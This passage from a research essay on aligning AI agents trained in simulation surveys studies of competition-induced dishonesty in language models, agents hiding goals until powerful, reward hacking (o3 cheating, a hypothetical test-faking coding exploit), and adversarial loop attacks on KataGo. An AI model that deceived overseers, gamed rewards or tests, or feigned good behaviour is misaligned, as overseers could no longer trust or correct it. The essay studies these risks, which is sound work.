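The tests then put the agents among players they had never met. Some of the agents that shared rewards had matched the selfish ones in training on two coordination games, but they did much worse with the new players. They had only met cooperators, so they kept cooperating with players who took advantage of them. Across all the games, agents that shared rewards tended to earn less for themselves than selfish agents, but the unfamiliar players around them earned more.

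Sharing rewards would be harder with people. The simulator scores how well each player is doing, and the designers can add that score to the agent's reward. People have no such score, so the designers would again need a proxy.

### Strategy or disposition

An agent that fights over scarce apples may have learned only that fighting increases its reward when apples are scarce. It could drop this strategy as soon as circumstances change. An agent with a competitive disposition would keep fighting even when fighting no longer increased its reward, or would look for ways to gain an advantage over new partners.

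Researchers could test this by training one group of agents where apples are scarce and another where they are plentiful, then putting both groups in the same new world with unfamiliar partners and nothing to gain from fighting. If the first group still attacked more often, its competitiveness would have carried over. Researchers could then measure how much further training is needed to remove the difference. A habit that disappeared after a few thousand episodes would be much less worrying than one that came back whenever an agent saw a chance to win.

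Some existing experiments come close to this. The Melting Pot agents that kept cooperating with exploiters showed that a social habit can survive a change of partners even when it no longer earns reward. There is no obvious reason an aggressive habit couldn't survive in the same way. But these agents couldn't update their weights during the tests. The agents in Gathering were even simpler, with small networks and no memory of earlier steps, and their designers describe what they learned as closer to habit than to deliberation. An agent like AdA, which works out the rules of each new world as it plays, might notice within minutes that fighting no longer earned reward.

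However, this flexibility may not remove an underlying goal. In *Multi-agent safety*, Richard Ngo (2020) expects a general AI trained among other agents to learn its most useful skills from interacting with them, while the reward itself is something unimportant, like virtual food. The agents might also come to value whatever helped in almost every situation, such as gathering resources and building coalitions. If developers then briefly trained such an agent to run a company without hoarding resources for itself, it could give up its old goal, or infer that the best way to achieve that goal was to behave well until it had more power. Ngo thinks the second is more likely because it requires only one extra inference, whereas giving up the goal requires undoing what a very long period of training had reinforced. No experiment has yet shown this in a simulation-trained agent, and current agents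 of this kind probably couldn't make the inference.

### Language models in competition

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what competition does to language models. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, with instructions to stay truthful. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and a simulated audience of 20 personas chose between them. The model then trained on the winner. A second method also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

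The researchers used GPT-4o to check the results for five kinds of harmful content. Averaged over the two training methods, harmful content became more common in nine of ten combinations of model and harm. With the second method, disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, and misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose from 2.3% to 2.6%. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Training against simulated customers also made Llama more persuasive to people, who preferred the trained model's sales pitch to the original's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

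This is good evidence that competing for an audience can reward dishonesty, even in models with a human prior. It is weak evidence of a competitive disposition, because El and Zou tested the models on new examples of their training tasks, not on work without competition. The audience might have rewarded exaggeration even without a rival. Training another model on each audience member's rating of a single message would help show what the competition added.

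### Selecting for cooperation or obedience

If competition can teach agents to be aggressive, different simulated worlds might teach them to be considerate or obedient. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes training agents in environments that reward honesty, cooperation and accepting correction, to imitate the forces that made people cooperative. Developers would then inspect the agents' networks and try to provoke bad behavior.

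Ngo proposes putting human instructions into the simulated world from early on, with large rewards for following them. The instructions should often conflict with the agent's existing goals, and some should call for actions that people would never want in reality, so that following instructions is the only goal that fits all the rewards. He has also suggested pairing a planner, which receives a complicated task, with a worker that gets the same reward but receives only short commands. If the task changes partway through and the worker has to serve many different planners, the worker does best by continuing to follow the planner's commands.

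One reader of *Multi-agent safety* objected that an agent that already wanted to survive and gather resources could learn to follow instructions to achieve those goals, just like the agent that ran the company. Ngo replied that instructions would come much earlier in training than the company work, perhaps 20% of the way through instead of 99%, and could work directly against the agent's other goals. Another reader pointed out that if agents obeyed a voice from the sky, other agents would benefit from climbing a tree and shouting "bring food." Agents would therefore learn to distrust any instruction that didn't have exactly the usual form, which could include instructions from people outside the simulator.

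Ngo also acknowledges that an agent might learn to obey many kinds of artificial agents but not people. Training with real people would help, but he expects it to be too expensive for more than a small part of the training. Encultured AI, a startup, argued for testing AI systems among simulated human-like cultures and as caretakers of living creatures, which would at least narrow the gap between artificial agents and people.

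### Whether cooperation would include people

A more optimistic argument is that agents would become cooperative without special effort by designers. Groups whose members trust one another should do better than groups whose members keep betraying one another, and something like this may have happened in human evolution.

Byrnes replies that competition between groups can favor kind agents only if some already exist, and that nobody knows how to build one with reinforcement learning. Evolution could select among many innate drives, which serve as the brain's reward function, over a huge number of lifetimes. AI developers write the reward function themselves and can't afford millions of large training runs to search for a better one. XLand's training did select among agents, but it varied only their training settings, not drives such as compassion.

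Byrnes also expects that advanced agents could cooperate without being kind. They could make detailed contracts, perhaps with ways of inspecting each other's intentions, or work in groups of copies of a single agent. Rivals could combine their resources to build a joint successor. These arrangements would let agents trust one another while remaining indifferent to people. Such agents might treat people well while they needed human cooperation, as a self-interested business partner would, but they might not once they could manage without it.

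*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) shows how cooperation can come from agents that are each trying to exploit the other. Researchers first trained agents that adapt to their opponent during a game, then trained new agents against them. The new agents learned extortion, taking advantage of the way their opponents adapted to get a larger share of the reward. But when two extortionists played each other, each pushed the other toward cooperating, both within a game and over the course of training.

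The researchers traced this to training against varied opponents, which forces an agent to work out whom it is facing. To test this, they told the agents who their opponent was in one experiment and trained them against only one other learning agent in another. They concluded that working out the opponent's identity was critical to cooperation. This is encouraging for designers who want agents to cooperate with one another, but the pressure to cooperate depends on a partner that can adapt and push back. It would give an agent no reason to cooperate with people who couldn't affect its reward.

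## Concepts learned without human text

An agent can have the goal of not hurting people only if it has some concept of a person and of being hurt. A language-model agent learns both concepts from text before it receives any reward. A simulation-trained agent forms whatever concepts help it predict its world and earn reward, and these may differ from the concepts people use.

The best evidence so far comes from AlphaZero and similar programs, which learned chess and Go without examples of human play. People have spent centuries naming the concepts that matter in both games.

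### How researchers look for a concept

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. To look for a concept, researchers train a small separate model, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the concept applies.

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to look for human concepts in AlphaZero's chess network. Other researchers had found such concepts in neural networks, but those networks had learned from human data. McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. Some concepts came from the evaluation code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and measured things like king safety or how freely the pieces can move. Others were simpler, such as whether one piece attacks two others at once.

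Each layer they studied has 16,384 activations. If z is the list of activations, the probe's prediction is

ĉ = w · z + b

Training picks the weights w and the constant b that best predict the concept in up to 100,000 positions from human games. A penalty on large weights makes the probe rely on only a few activations. The probe's score on new positions is

r² = 1 − (probe's squared error) / (squared error from always guessing the average)

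so a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

The probe has to be simple. The board contains all the information needed to work out, for instance, whether a queen is under attack, so a powerful probe could do that calculation itself. If a simple probe succeeds on the activations but fails on the raw board, the network has probably done the calculation. McGrath and colleagues made this comparison, and also trained probes to predict random numbers as a control.

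A high probe score doesn't show that the network uses the concept. The probe may be detecting something that usually accompanies it, such as the number of enemy pieces near the king rather than king safety. To test for use, researchers can change the activations and see whether the network's behavior changes. A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may encode the concept in a form that a simple probe can't detect. Probing is also limited to the concepts that researchers think to look for.

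### Human concepts in AlphaZero

For the first 16,000 of AlphaZero's million training steps, probes could hardly predict Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position. From step 64,000 on, they predicted it with an r² above 0.75 once the input had passed through ten layers. Many other concepts became easier to predict from about step 32,000, when AlphaZero's choice of opening moves was also changing quickly. A second training run gave very similar results. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, so the network calculates at least one move ahead before the search begins.

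A few concepts never became readable, and many of these involved pawns. Others, including threats, were easier to read in the early layers than in the later ones. The network may use this second group as intermediate steps and then discard them.

In 12 positions, the probe's estimate of Stockfish's evaluation was far too favorable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation code can ignore such captures because its search handles them separately, but AlphaZero's network apparently takes them into account.

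These results are strong evidence that human concepts can arise without human data. But chess is a favorable case, because AlphaZero's input already lists each type of piece separately, and people developed their chess concepts to win the same game that AlphaZero was trained to win.

### Concepts that people lacked

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't. They couldn't train ordinary probes, because nobody could label the examples. Instead they used AlphaZero's search, which finds a preferred line of play in each position and several inferior ones. They looked for a list of weights v, mostly zeros, such that

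v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ comes from the preferred line and z⁻ from an inferior one. The weights then pick out something that the preferred line has more of. In other cases they reversed the inequality, to find things that AlphaZero avoids.

Schut and colleagues tried to teach each candidate concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on positions that illustrated the concept. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidates as useless. They then dropped 27.1% of the remainder as already familiar, because activations from human games could describe them about as well as activations from AlphaZero's games.

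They also tested their general method on known human concepts. Shifting the network's activations toward a concept made AlphaZero better at puzzles that required it, which is evidence that the network uses such concepts.

Four leading grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, tried puzzles based on the new concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles of the same kinds. Their scores, which measured agreement with AlphaZero's moves, rose by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each grandmaster solved only 12 or 16 puzzles at each stage, so the smallest gain was a single puzzle. Together they got 13 of 52 puzzles right before studying the solutions and 24 of 52 afterward. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to its style.

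The new concepts often combined familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. In one position, AlphaZero planned to gain space by advancing a pawn near its own king, which left the king exposed. A grandmaster called the idea "not natural." AlphaZero generally gave less weight to the value of the pieces than people do, and more to space and active play. An overseer could therefore find every familiar concept in an agent's network and still misjudge what the agent would do, by assuming that it weighed those concepts as people do.

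### Reading a plan

A simulation-trained agent may produce no written reasoning for overseers to check, so it would be useful to read its plans from its activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Planning ahead helps because a careless push can leave a box stuck against a wall.

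Researchers trained probes for concepts that a planner would need, watched plans form in a reinforcement learning agent's activations, and then changed those activations. The agent's behavior changed too, which showed that the plans helped control it. The plans first appeared at about the same point in training as the agent's ability to benefit from extra computing time before moving. The agent's method resembled a search that works forward from the current position and backward from the goal at the same time.

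This agent learned to plan even though it was model-free, so developers can't assume that a model-free agent only repeats what worked before. The result is also encouraging for oversight, because the researchers could read the plans without any language. But they knew the rules of Sokoban and could guess what a plan would look like. It would be much harder to guess which concepts to probe for in an agent that runs a factory.

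### A flaw in a basic concept

In Go, connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty, so a strong player has to know how many liberties each group has.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker learned to lure KataGo into forming a large loop of stones, then captured the whole loop. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker played so badly that it lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from its games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online,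 and he also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, offered an explanation in the discussion under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each layer of KataGo's network passes information only between neighboring points on the board. A simple way to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone, adding each stone's own liberties. This works if the group is a line or branches like a tree. In a loop, the total can go all the way around, so the network may count the same liberties two or three times. Wu found that breaking the loop usually removed the error, even if the stones inside were still surrounded. He estimated that large loops matter in fewer than 0.1% of games, so training put little pressure on the network to learn a better method.

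*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses. The first, which KataGo's developers had already adopted, was to start a small share of training games from positions with loops. The second was to alternate between training an attacker and training the defender, for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which can pass information directly between distant points on the board. New attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the loop.

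| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, no defense | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, no defense | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo in May 2024, trained on loops | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The transformer's failure suggests that neighbor-to-neighbor messages aren't the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes. In self-play, an agent's opponent is a copy of itself, which is supposed to exploit its mistakes, but a copy that misjudges loops in the same way won't try to capture them.

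Each defender learned to beat the attackers it had trained against, and new attacks on it were harder to find. One new attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round defender when the defender searched 512 steps per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. But the defenders did not learn the general idea, which people can easily explain to a beginner.

Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness involving a rule against repeating earlier positions. In *Beyond the Board*, Wu reports that KataGo's predictions were the same under every version of the rule in positions where the rule decided the result. The network had apparently learned to ignore the rule because it so rarely matters.

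The latest of these tests used a network from May 2024, and KataGo has continued training since. It remains stronger than any person in ordinary play. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top player, became the first professional to beat it in an official game, but he had a two-stone handicap in his favor (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*).

The attacks also show a limitation of probes. A probe for liberties could score almost perfectly on ordinary games, which rarely contain large loops, so researchers would have no reason to suspect a problem. An agent's concept of a person could have similar gaps. An agent that searches widely for high-scoring plans might find those gaps without any attacker, because its estimates would include no penalty for hurting someone it doesn't recognize as a person.

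### Whether capable learners converge

The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason for optimism. A tree contains billions of cells, but its location and species predict most of what matters about it, so any learner with limited memory would benefit from a concept of trees. If certain concepts are this useful to any learner, an agent trained in simulation should learn many of the same ones as people.

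Commenters on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* disagreed about whether KataGo counts against this. One argued that liberties are about as clear as a concept can be, yet KataGo learned something slightly different. Another replied that it had almost learned the natural concept and only needed more robust training. Wu pointed out two simple ways to count liberties. Counting each empty point once is simpler mathematically, but adding up counts from neighboring stones takes less memory, and the two methods agree in nearly every game. Which concept is more natural therefore depends partly on the learner and its training data.

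The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks get larger and more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text. One way to measure this similarity is to give two networks the same 1,000 items and find each item's ten nearest neighbors in each network's activations. If four of the ten neighbors match on average, the overlap is 40%, compared with about 1% by chance.

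*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the networks converge to. However, Gröger and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for purely statistical reasons. As *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) explains, correcting for this removed most of the trend in overall similarity, but larger networks still matched more closely on which items were close neighbors. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend, so whether networks converge overall remains open.

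*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models. On one measure of similarity, untrained models scored 0.86 and trained models scored 0.61, so at least some of the similarity must come from the models' shared design. The trained models were most alike in how they processed their input, but this similarity did not extend to their reasoning.

Most of this research concerns images and text, which people have already selected and described. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) says that convergence is still largely unexplored in models that predict the results of actions, which are much closer to a simulation-trained agent. Another problem is that two networks can agree on one set of inputs and differ on others, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) points out and KataGo illustrates.

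### Concepts that depend on social life

Convergence with human concepts is most plausible for physical objects. In any world with solid objects, an agent that keeps track of them can predict more and earn more reward. Convergence is less plausible for consent, which depends on what a person understands and whether they are free to refuse, so the same physical action can be welcome to one person and a serious wrong to another.

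Suppose an agent treats simulated patients and gets reward for improving their health. If a treatment works equally well whether or not the patient agreed to it, knowing about consent doesn't help the agent predict outcomes or get reward, so training gives it no reason to learn the concept. The designers could make patients stay away from the clinic after being treated against their will. The agent would then need to distinguish the two cases, but it might only have to learn whether the patient said yes. To teach the difference between saying yes and consenting, the simulator would also need patients who say yes because they are frightened or misinformed, and who act differently afterward. The designers would have to program in much of the concept they hoped the agent would discover.

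Training alongside other learning agents could give an agent some social experience that nobody scripted. Agents that trade with one another might form concepts similar to promises or property, but these concepts would fit the agents' own circumstances. In XLand, for example, removed players soon come back, so an agent trained there might at most learn that removing a player delays that player briefly.

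A capable agent could also learn human concepts later, by observing people or reading. This might not take long. In the chess experiments, a student network learned a new concept in 50 passes through a small set of examples, and would have needed at least 10,000 to reach the same level through self-play.

But learning to recognize consent would not make the agent care about it. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's value function depended mainly on the value of the pieces early in training, and that king safety became important only much later. AlphaZero came to value king safety because it helped it win games. An agent that learned about consent late in training might likewise value it only when it served goals the agent already had.

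## What is lost when the agent never imitates people

Training on human text teaches a language model human concepts and also makes it act much as people do, even before it receives any reward. An agent trained in simulation could learn a great deal about people and still have no tendency to behave like them.

### Knowing about people and behaving like them

*LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the example of a model that has only learned to predict text. It may continue "I'm cold" with a remark about putting on a coat. Training made those words likely because people write such things, and the model writes by drawing words from the same probabilities it uses to predict text. If developers connect its output to a robot, the robot may fetch a coat. *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) calls this a "magical transmutation" of observations into behavior,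 because the model needs neither a reward nor a wish to imitate anyone to behave this way.

A reinforcement learning agent doesn't automatically copy the people it watches. In an example from Byrnes, a man called Ahmed stands in line and gets ice cream a few minutes later. An agent that sees this learns that standing in line leads to ice cream, and it may also learn what Ahmed wants. But it will join the line only if it already values ice cream. Byrnes points out that hunters also work out what their prey wants, and an agent that needs the spot where Ahmed is standing could likewise use what it has learned to lure him away.

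Byrnes argues that people copy one another because they want to. Someone may try skateboarding because a friend has taken it up, or avoid it because someone they despise does it. An agent trained in simulation could likewise learn to copy others where copying earned reward, but it would have no reason to continue where it didn't.

### The mathematics of staying near a human policy

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage. The model then maximizes

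E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where r is the reward, π is the new policy, π₀ is the starting policy and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the outputs y that the new policy produces. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and large if the new policy often does things that the old one almost never did.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best policy in a few lines. For a fixed prompt, set the derivative with respect to each probability π(y) to zero, with a multiplier λ to make the probabilities sum to 1:

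r(y) − β(log π(y) − log π₀(y) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the total 1. Physicists know this form as the Boltzmann distribution, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that control theorists were using it in the 2000s, before language-model researchers largely rediscovered it. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret π₀ as a prior belief about how to behave and the reward as evidence that updates it.

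Z cancels when two outputs are compared, which leaves a simple rule:

new odds = starting odds × exp(reward difference / β)

In a hypothetical case, a coding assistant can either solve a problem honestly or fake the result with an exploit that earns 10 more points of reward. People rarely write such exploits, so the odds of the exploit against the honest solution start at one to a million. Training multiplies these odds by exp(10/β). With β = 1, this factor is about 22,000, and the odds rise to only 0.02 to 1. With β = 0.5, it is about 485 million, and the odds rise to about 485 to 1 in favor of the exploit.

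The change is so sharp because the penalty is subtracted from the reward. A policy that always does something with a starting probability of one in a million loses β times the natural logarithm of a million, or 13.8β points. This is more than the 10 points it gains when β = 1, and less when β = 0.5. The gain and the penalty are equal at β ≈ 0.72.

The protection therefore works against behavior that people rarely show, as long as the extra reward isn't too large. It fails if developers lower β to improve performance, or if there are many ways to cheat. With a thousand different exploits like this one, the combined odds would be 22 to 1 in favor of cheating even at β = 1.

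Korbak and Perez point out that without any penalty, maximizing reward makes the model collapse into a narrow set of outputs. According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), as the penalty's weight β approaches zero, the policy concentrates on the best-rewarded responses that the starting policy could produce. Language models give nearly every word some probability, so in principle this restriction excludes very few responses. In practice, a long exploit may start out so improbable that training never samples it.

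Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically, in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, that the penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent when the starting policy is only a prediction of what a trusted person would do. In an unfamiliar situation a good predictor is unsure, so it may give a 1% chance to something the person would never do. The penalty for always doing that thing is then only 4.6β. Today's systems are too weak to fail in exactly this way, but an experiment with a language model gave the result some support. Cohen and colleagues propose a stricter principle, "Don't do anything I mightn't do," which so far exists only in theory.

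An agent that starts from random behavior lacks the protection that imitating people can provide. Its starting policy is uniform, a special case that *Advantage Matching* (2026) identifies with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a standard method that rewards an agent for varied behavior. An exploit and an honest solution of the same length start out equally likely, so at β = 1 the exploit is favored by about 22,000 to 1. Raising β doesn't help much, because it makes the agent more random but never makes the exploit less likely than the honest solution. Designers could instead penalize departures from an earlier, tested version of the agent, but that version would have only the habits it had learned from reward.

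### Byrnes's argument that such agents would be indifferent to people

An AI that builds up a company over several years needs some way to find actions that work. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that only two ways work in practice. Either the AI does what a skilled person would do, or it has goals and searches for actions that achieve them. Reinforcement learning and planning work the second way. They search for whatever scores well, and harm to people counts against a plan only if the reward function, or something learned from it, penalizes that harm.

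Byrnes thinks harmless-sounding goals become dangerous when the agent never imitates people. A reward for making the user happy favors drugging the user if that works better than helping, and a penalty for lying in effect punishes the agent only for getting caught.

People are the obvious counterexample, because on Byrnes's account human brains also choose actions by reinforcement learning and planning, yet most people are not ruthless. He attributes this to their unusual reward function, which he locates mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Evolution gave people innate rewards for food and penalties for pain, but also social drives that make compassion and fitting in feel good in themselves. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he estimates that more than 95% of people have these drives. He also says that psychologists who tried to teach psychopaths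 to care about others only made them better at faking empathy, which suggests that upbringing can't easily replace the drives.

If Byrnes is right about the brain, people show that a reinforcement learner can be kind, and that kindness depends on its reward function. Nobody yet knows how to write human social drives as code, though Byrnes and others are working on reward functions that might serve the same purpose.

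The lack of imitation also affects how to interpret good behavior. It's reasonable to think a person's kindness is real, because most people have social drives. Byrnes accepts a similar inference for language models that have had little reinforcement learning, since their kindness comes from human text. He rejects that inference for an agent trained only on reward, because such an agent would act kindly whether it cared about people or merely needed their cooperation.

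The argument is stronger for indifference than for ruthlessness. If nothing in training ever rewarded concern for people, it is hard to see where that concern would come from. But the agent would harm people only if doing so also served its goals and it was capable enough to plan it. Byrnes describes a future planner that works somewhat like a brain and pursues long-term goals. XLand's agents mostly acted on trained habits over two-minute games, so they fit this description much less well. His practical evidence is mainly specification gaming by narrow agents, which shows that they disregard what designers want but is weak evidence of how a general agent would treat people.

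### The philosophical case for language agents

*Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, argues that agents built on language models are much safer than traditional reinforcement learning agents. It defines a language agent as a language model combined with a program that stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as ordinary sentences. In Smallville, a simulated town whose residents were all language agents, a resident called Sam Moore woke up with the goal of running in a local election and spent the day campaigning.

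They think this design deals with three problems. The first is reward misspecification. The designer can write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" instead of a formula for stacking the blocks, and the model can use common sense to interpret the instruction. The second is goal misgeneralization. A reinforcement learning agent rewarded for opening chests with keys may come to value keys in themselves, whereas a language agent can work out that spare keys are useless. The third is interpretability. Overseers can read the agent's goals and plans.

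To show how this could affect the risk of catastrophe from losing control of a general AI, they took the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's estimates and reduced them in two ways.

| Condition, assuming the earlier ones hold | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe systems are much harder to build than comparable unsafe ones | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
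| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

These figures are illustrations rather than measurements. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini first estimated the reductions in words, such as "very substantially", and then tried two numerical interpretations of those words.

The argument also assumes that the language model inside the agent doesn't know its outputs are controlling an agent, and that nobody updates its weights while it works. The model could then do little to pursue goals of its own except leave notes in a memory that people can read. The first assumption no longer holds, because developers now train language models by reinforcement learning on the tasks they will do as agents. Writing a goal in plain English also does not guarantee that the agent will pursue it, since o3 understood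 what its users wanted and cheated anyway.

The argument is still persuasive as a comparison. A simulation-trained agent has no sentences that state its goals and no common sense drawn from text to fill in what its designers left out. The philosophers also recognized that developers might build one anyway, because language agents may do badly at tasks that require know-how or experimentation. Yum later objected that agents that are easier to align are also easier to misuse. Kirk-Giannini replied that the original claim was only about people losing control of an AI, not about people using one to do harm.

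### How much of a language model comes from people

Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning has not replaced most of what language models learned from text. If it had, the comparison with them would matter less. In an invented example, a model with random weights has a 10⁻⁵⁰ chance of writing a certain difficult proof. Training on text raises this to 0.1%, and later stages, mostly reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, raise it to 30%. Training on text therefore contributes about 156 doublings and the later stages about 8. Those 8 doublings turn a model that almost always fails into a useful one, which explains why companies pay for the later stages.

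Evidence from real models supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that when a model trained by reinforcement learning could solve a problem, the version without that training could usually solve it too, given up to a thousand or so tries. Another study that Byrnes cites examined the networks' internals and concluded that reinforcement learning mainly taught models when to use reasoning methods they already had. But Liu and colleagues reported in the same year that models trained for longer solved problems that the original model never solved. Byrnes isn't convinced that this required new methods. If a problem takes 20 correct steps and the model gets each right 10% of the time, it will practically never succeed. If training raises that to 95%, the model will succeed 36% of the time, even though it could already do every step before.

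All these studies used open models that are now old. A more recent clue is that models still mostly reason in readable language. Rewarding only the final answer does nothing to keep the reasoning readable, so heavy reinforcement learning should have made it less so. One commenter replied that readable reasoning can leave out or misrepresent much of the computation behind it.

Another objection, more important for safety, is that a model's goals might take very little information to specify compared with what it knows, so a small amount of reinforcement learning could change its goals without changing its knowledge. The o3 experiments support this, since the model came to side with its grader more often over a single stretch of reinforcement learning. Byrnes agrees that knowing how much of a model's ability comes from text isn't enough to tell how safe it is. He considers it a bad sign that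 a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning already causes obvious trouble.

### How the human prior could wear off

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates how this might happen with a card game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever comes next, and everything else loses. Suppose a model learns from random players and then plays as it predicts a winner would. Two thirds of the random players who won started with a heart. Because the model learned from them, it usually starts with a heart too, although playing three diamonds would guarantee a win.

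If the model then retrains on its own winning games, the odds of starting with a diamond go from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1, then 4:1, and keep doubling. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to optimal play in the limit. They present this as a way to fix a weakness, but the same process would also remove a scruple that reduced the model's reward. Habits that don't affect reward would keep their original odds. A coding model might therefore stay polite but lose its reluctance to edit the tests.

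Training on human ratings can't easily prevent this. Raters prefer kind answers, but a model that would later turn on its users can give the same answers as one that wouldn't, so the training reinforces both kinds of model. Byrnes expects later training on checkable tasks to favor the ruthless kind, because it rewards success by any means. He doesn't know how quickly this would happen.

The human manner may also be shallow. A model that predicts text learns to write as many different characters, and users can sometimes get it to drop its usual one. Human text also contains plenty of cruelty, which an agent trained without text would at least not copy. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, made death threats in 2023. According to Byrnes, it had learned only by imitation, and it misbehaved in a recognizably human way. One commenter found the link to human text less reassuring, because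 that text includes the notebooks of sociopaths and stories about deliberately strange aliens. Reinforcement learning could combine and exaggerate such material into something that resembles no actual person.

Some critics of Byrnes hope that a model trained first on text and then on reward will keep human-like goals as it becomes more capable. He replies with a thought experiment in which language models are sealed in a box for thousands of years and told to invent new sciences. They would need to decide which new ideas to keep. He argues that only results could guide that choice for so long, and that the influence of the original text would gradually fade. A critic answers that people also judge ideas by results without becoming ruthless, so a good enough imitation of people might do the same.

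### Who became more optimistic

Language models have made some researchers much less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. He thinks models trained on human data now understand human values "fairly innately." A month later David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% after finding current models more aligned than he expected.

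Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that the problem is still unsolved even though most current language models are "pretty well aligned." He lowered his estimate of the chance that pretraining alone leads to catastrophic misalignment from 5–10% to 1–5%. He thinks a little reinforcement learning mostly brings out a character that the model already learned from text, but that a lot of it, on tasks like running a business for years, could build a new agent with long-term goals and an incentive to hide them. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from such extensive training at 20–25%. This risk still worries him most, because developers had done little training of that kind.

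Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Byrnes expects any AI that gets far beyond human knowledge to do so through reinforcement learning and planning, even if it starts as a language model.

Much of the optimism doesn't carry over to a simulation-trained agent, which never learns from human data. Garriga-Alonso is also optimistic because AI has improved gradually, so developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. That reason might carry over, but progress may be less gradual without human data. Byrnes points out that AlphaZero quickly surpassed centuries of human work on chess and Go. One commenter replied that Go has features that few other fields share, so a general agent would probably advance more slowly.

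## Transfer from the simulator to the real world

AlphaZero practiced exactly the game of Go that it later played. A general agent trained in simulated factories would have to work in real ones, where floors are slippery, motors respond late and people do things no programmer expected. The agent's skills may fail there. It may also remain skilled but pursue the wrong goal, which is usually worse.

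### Making skills survive the move

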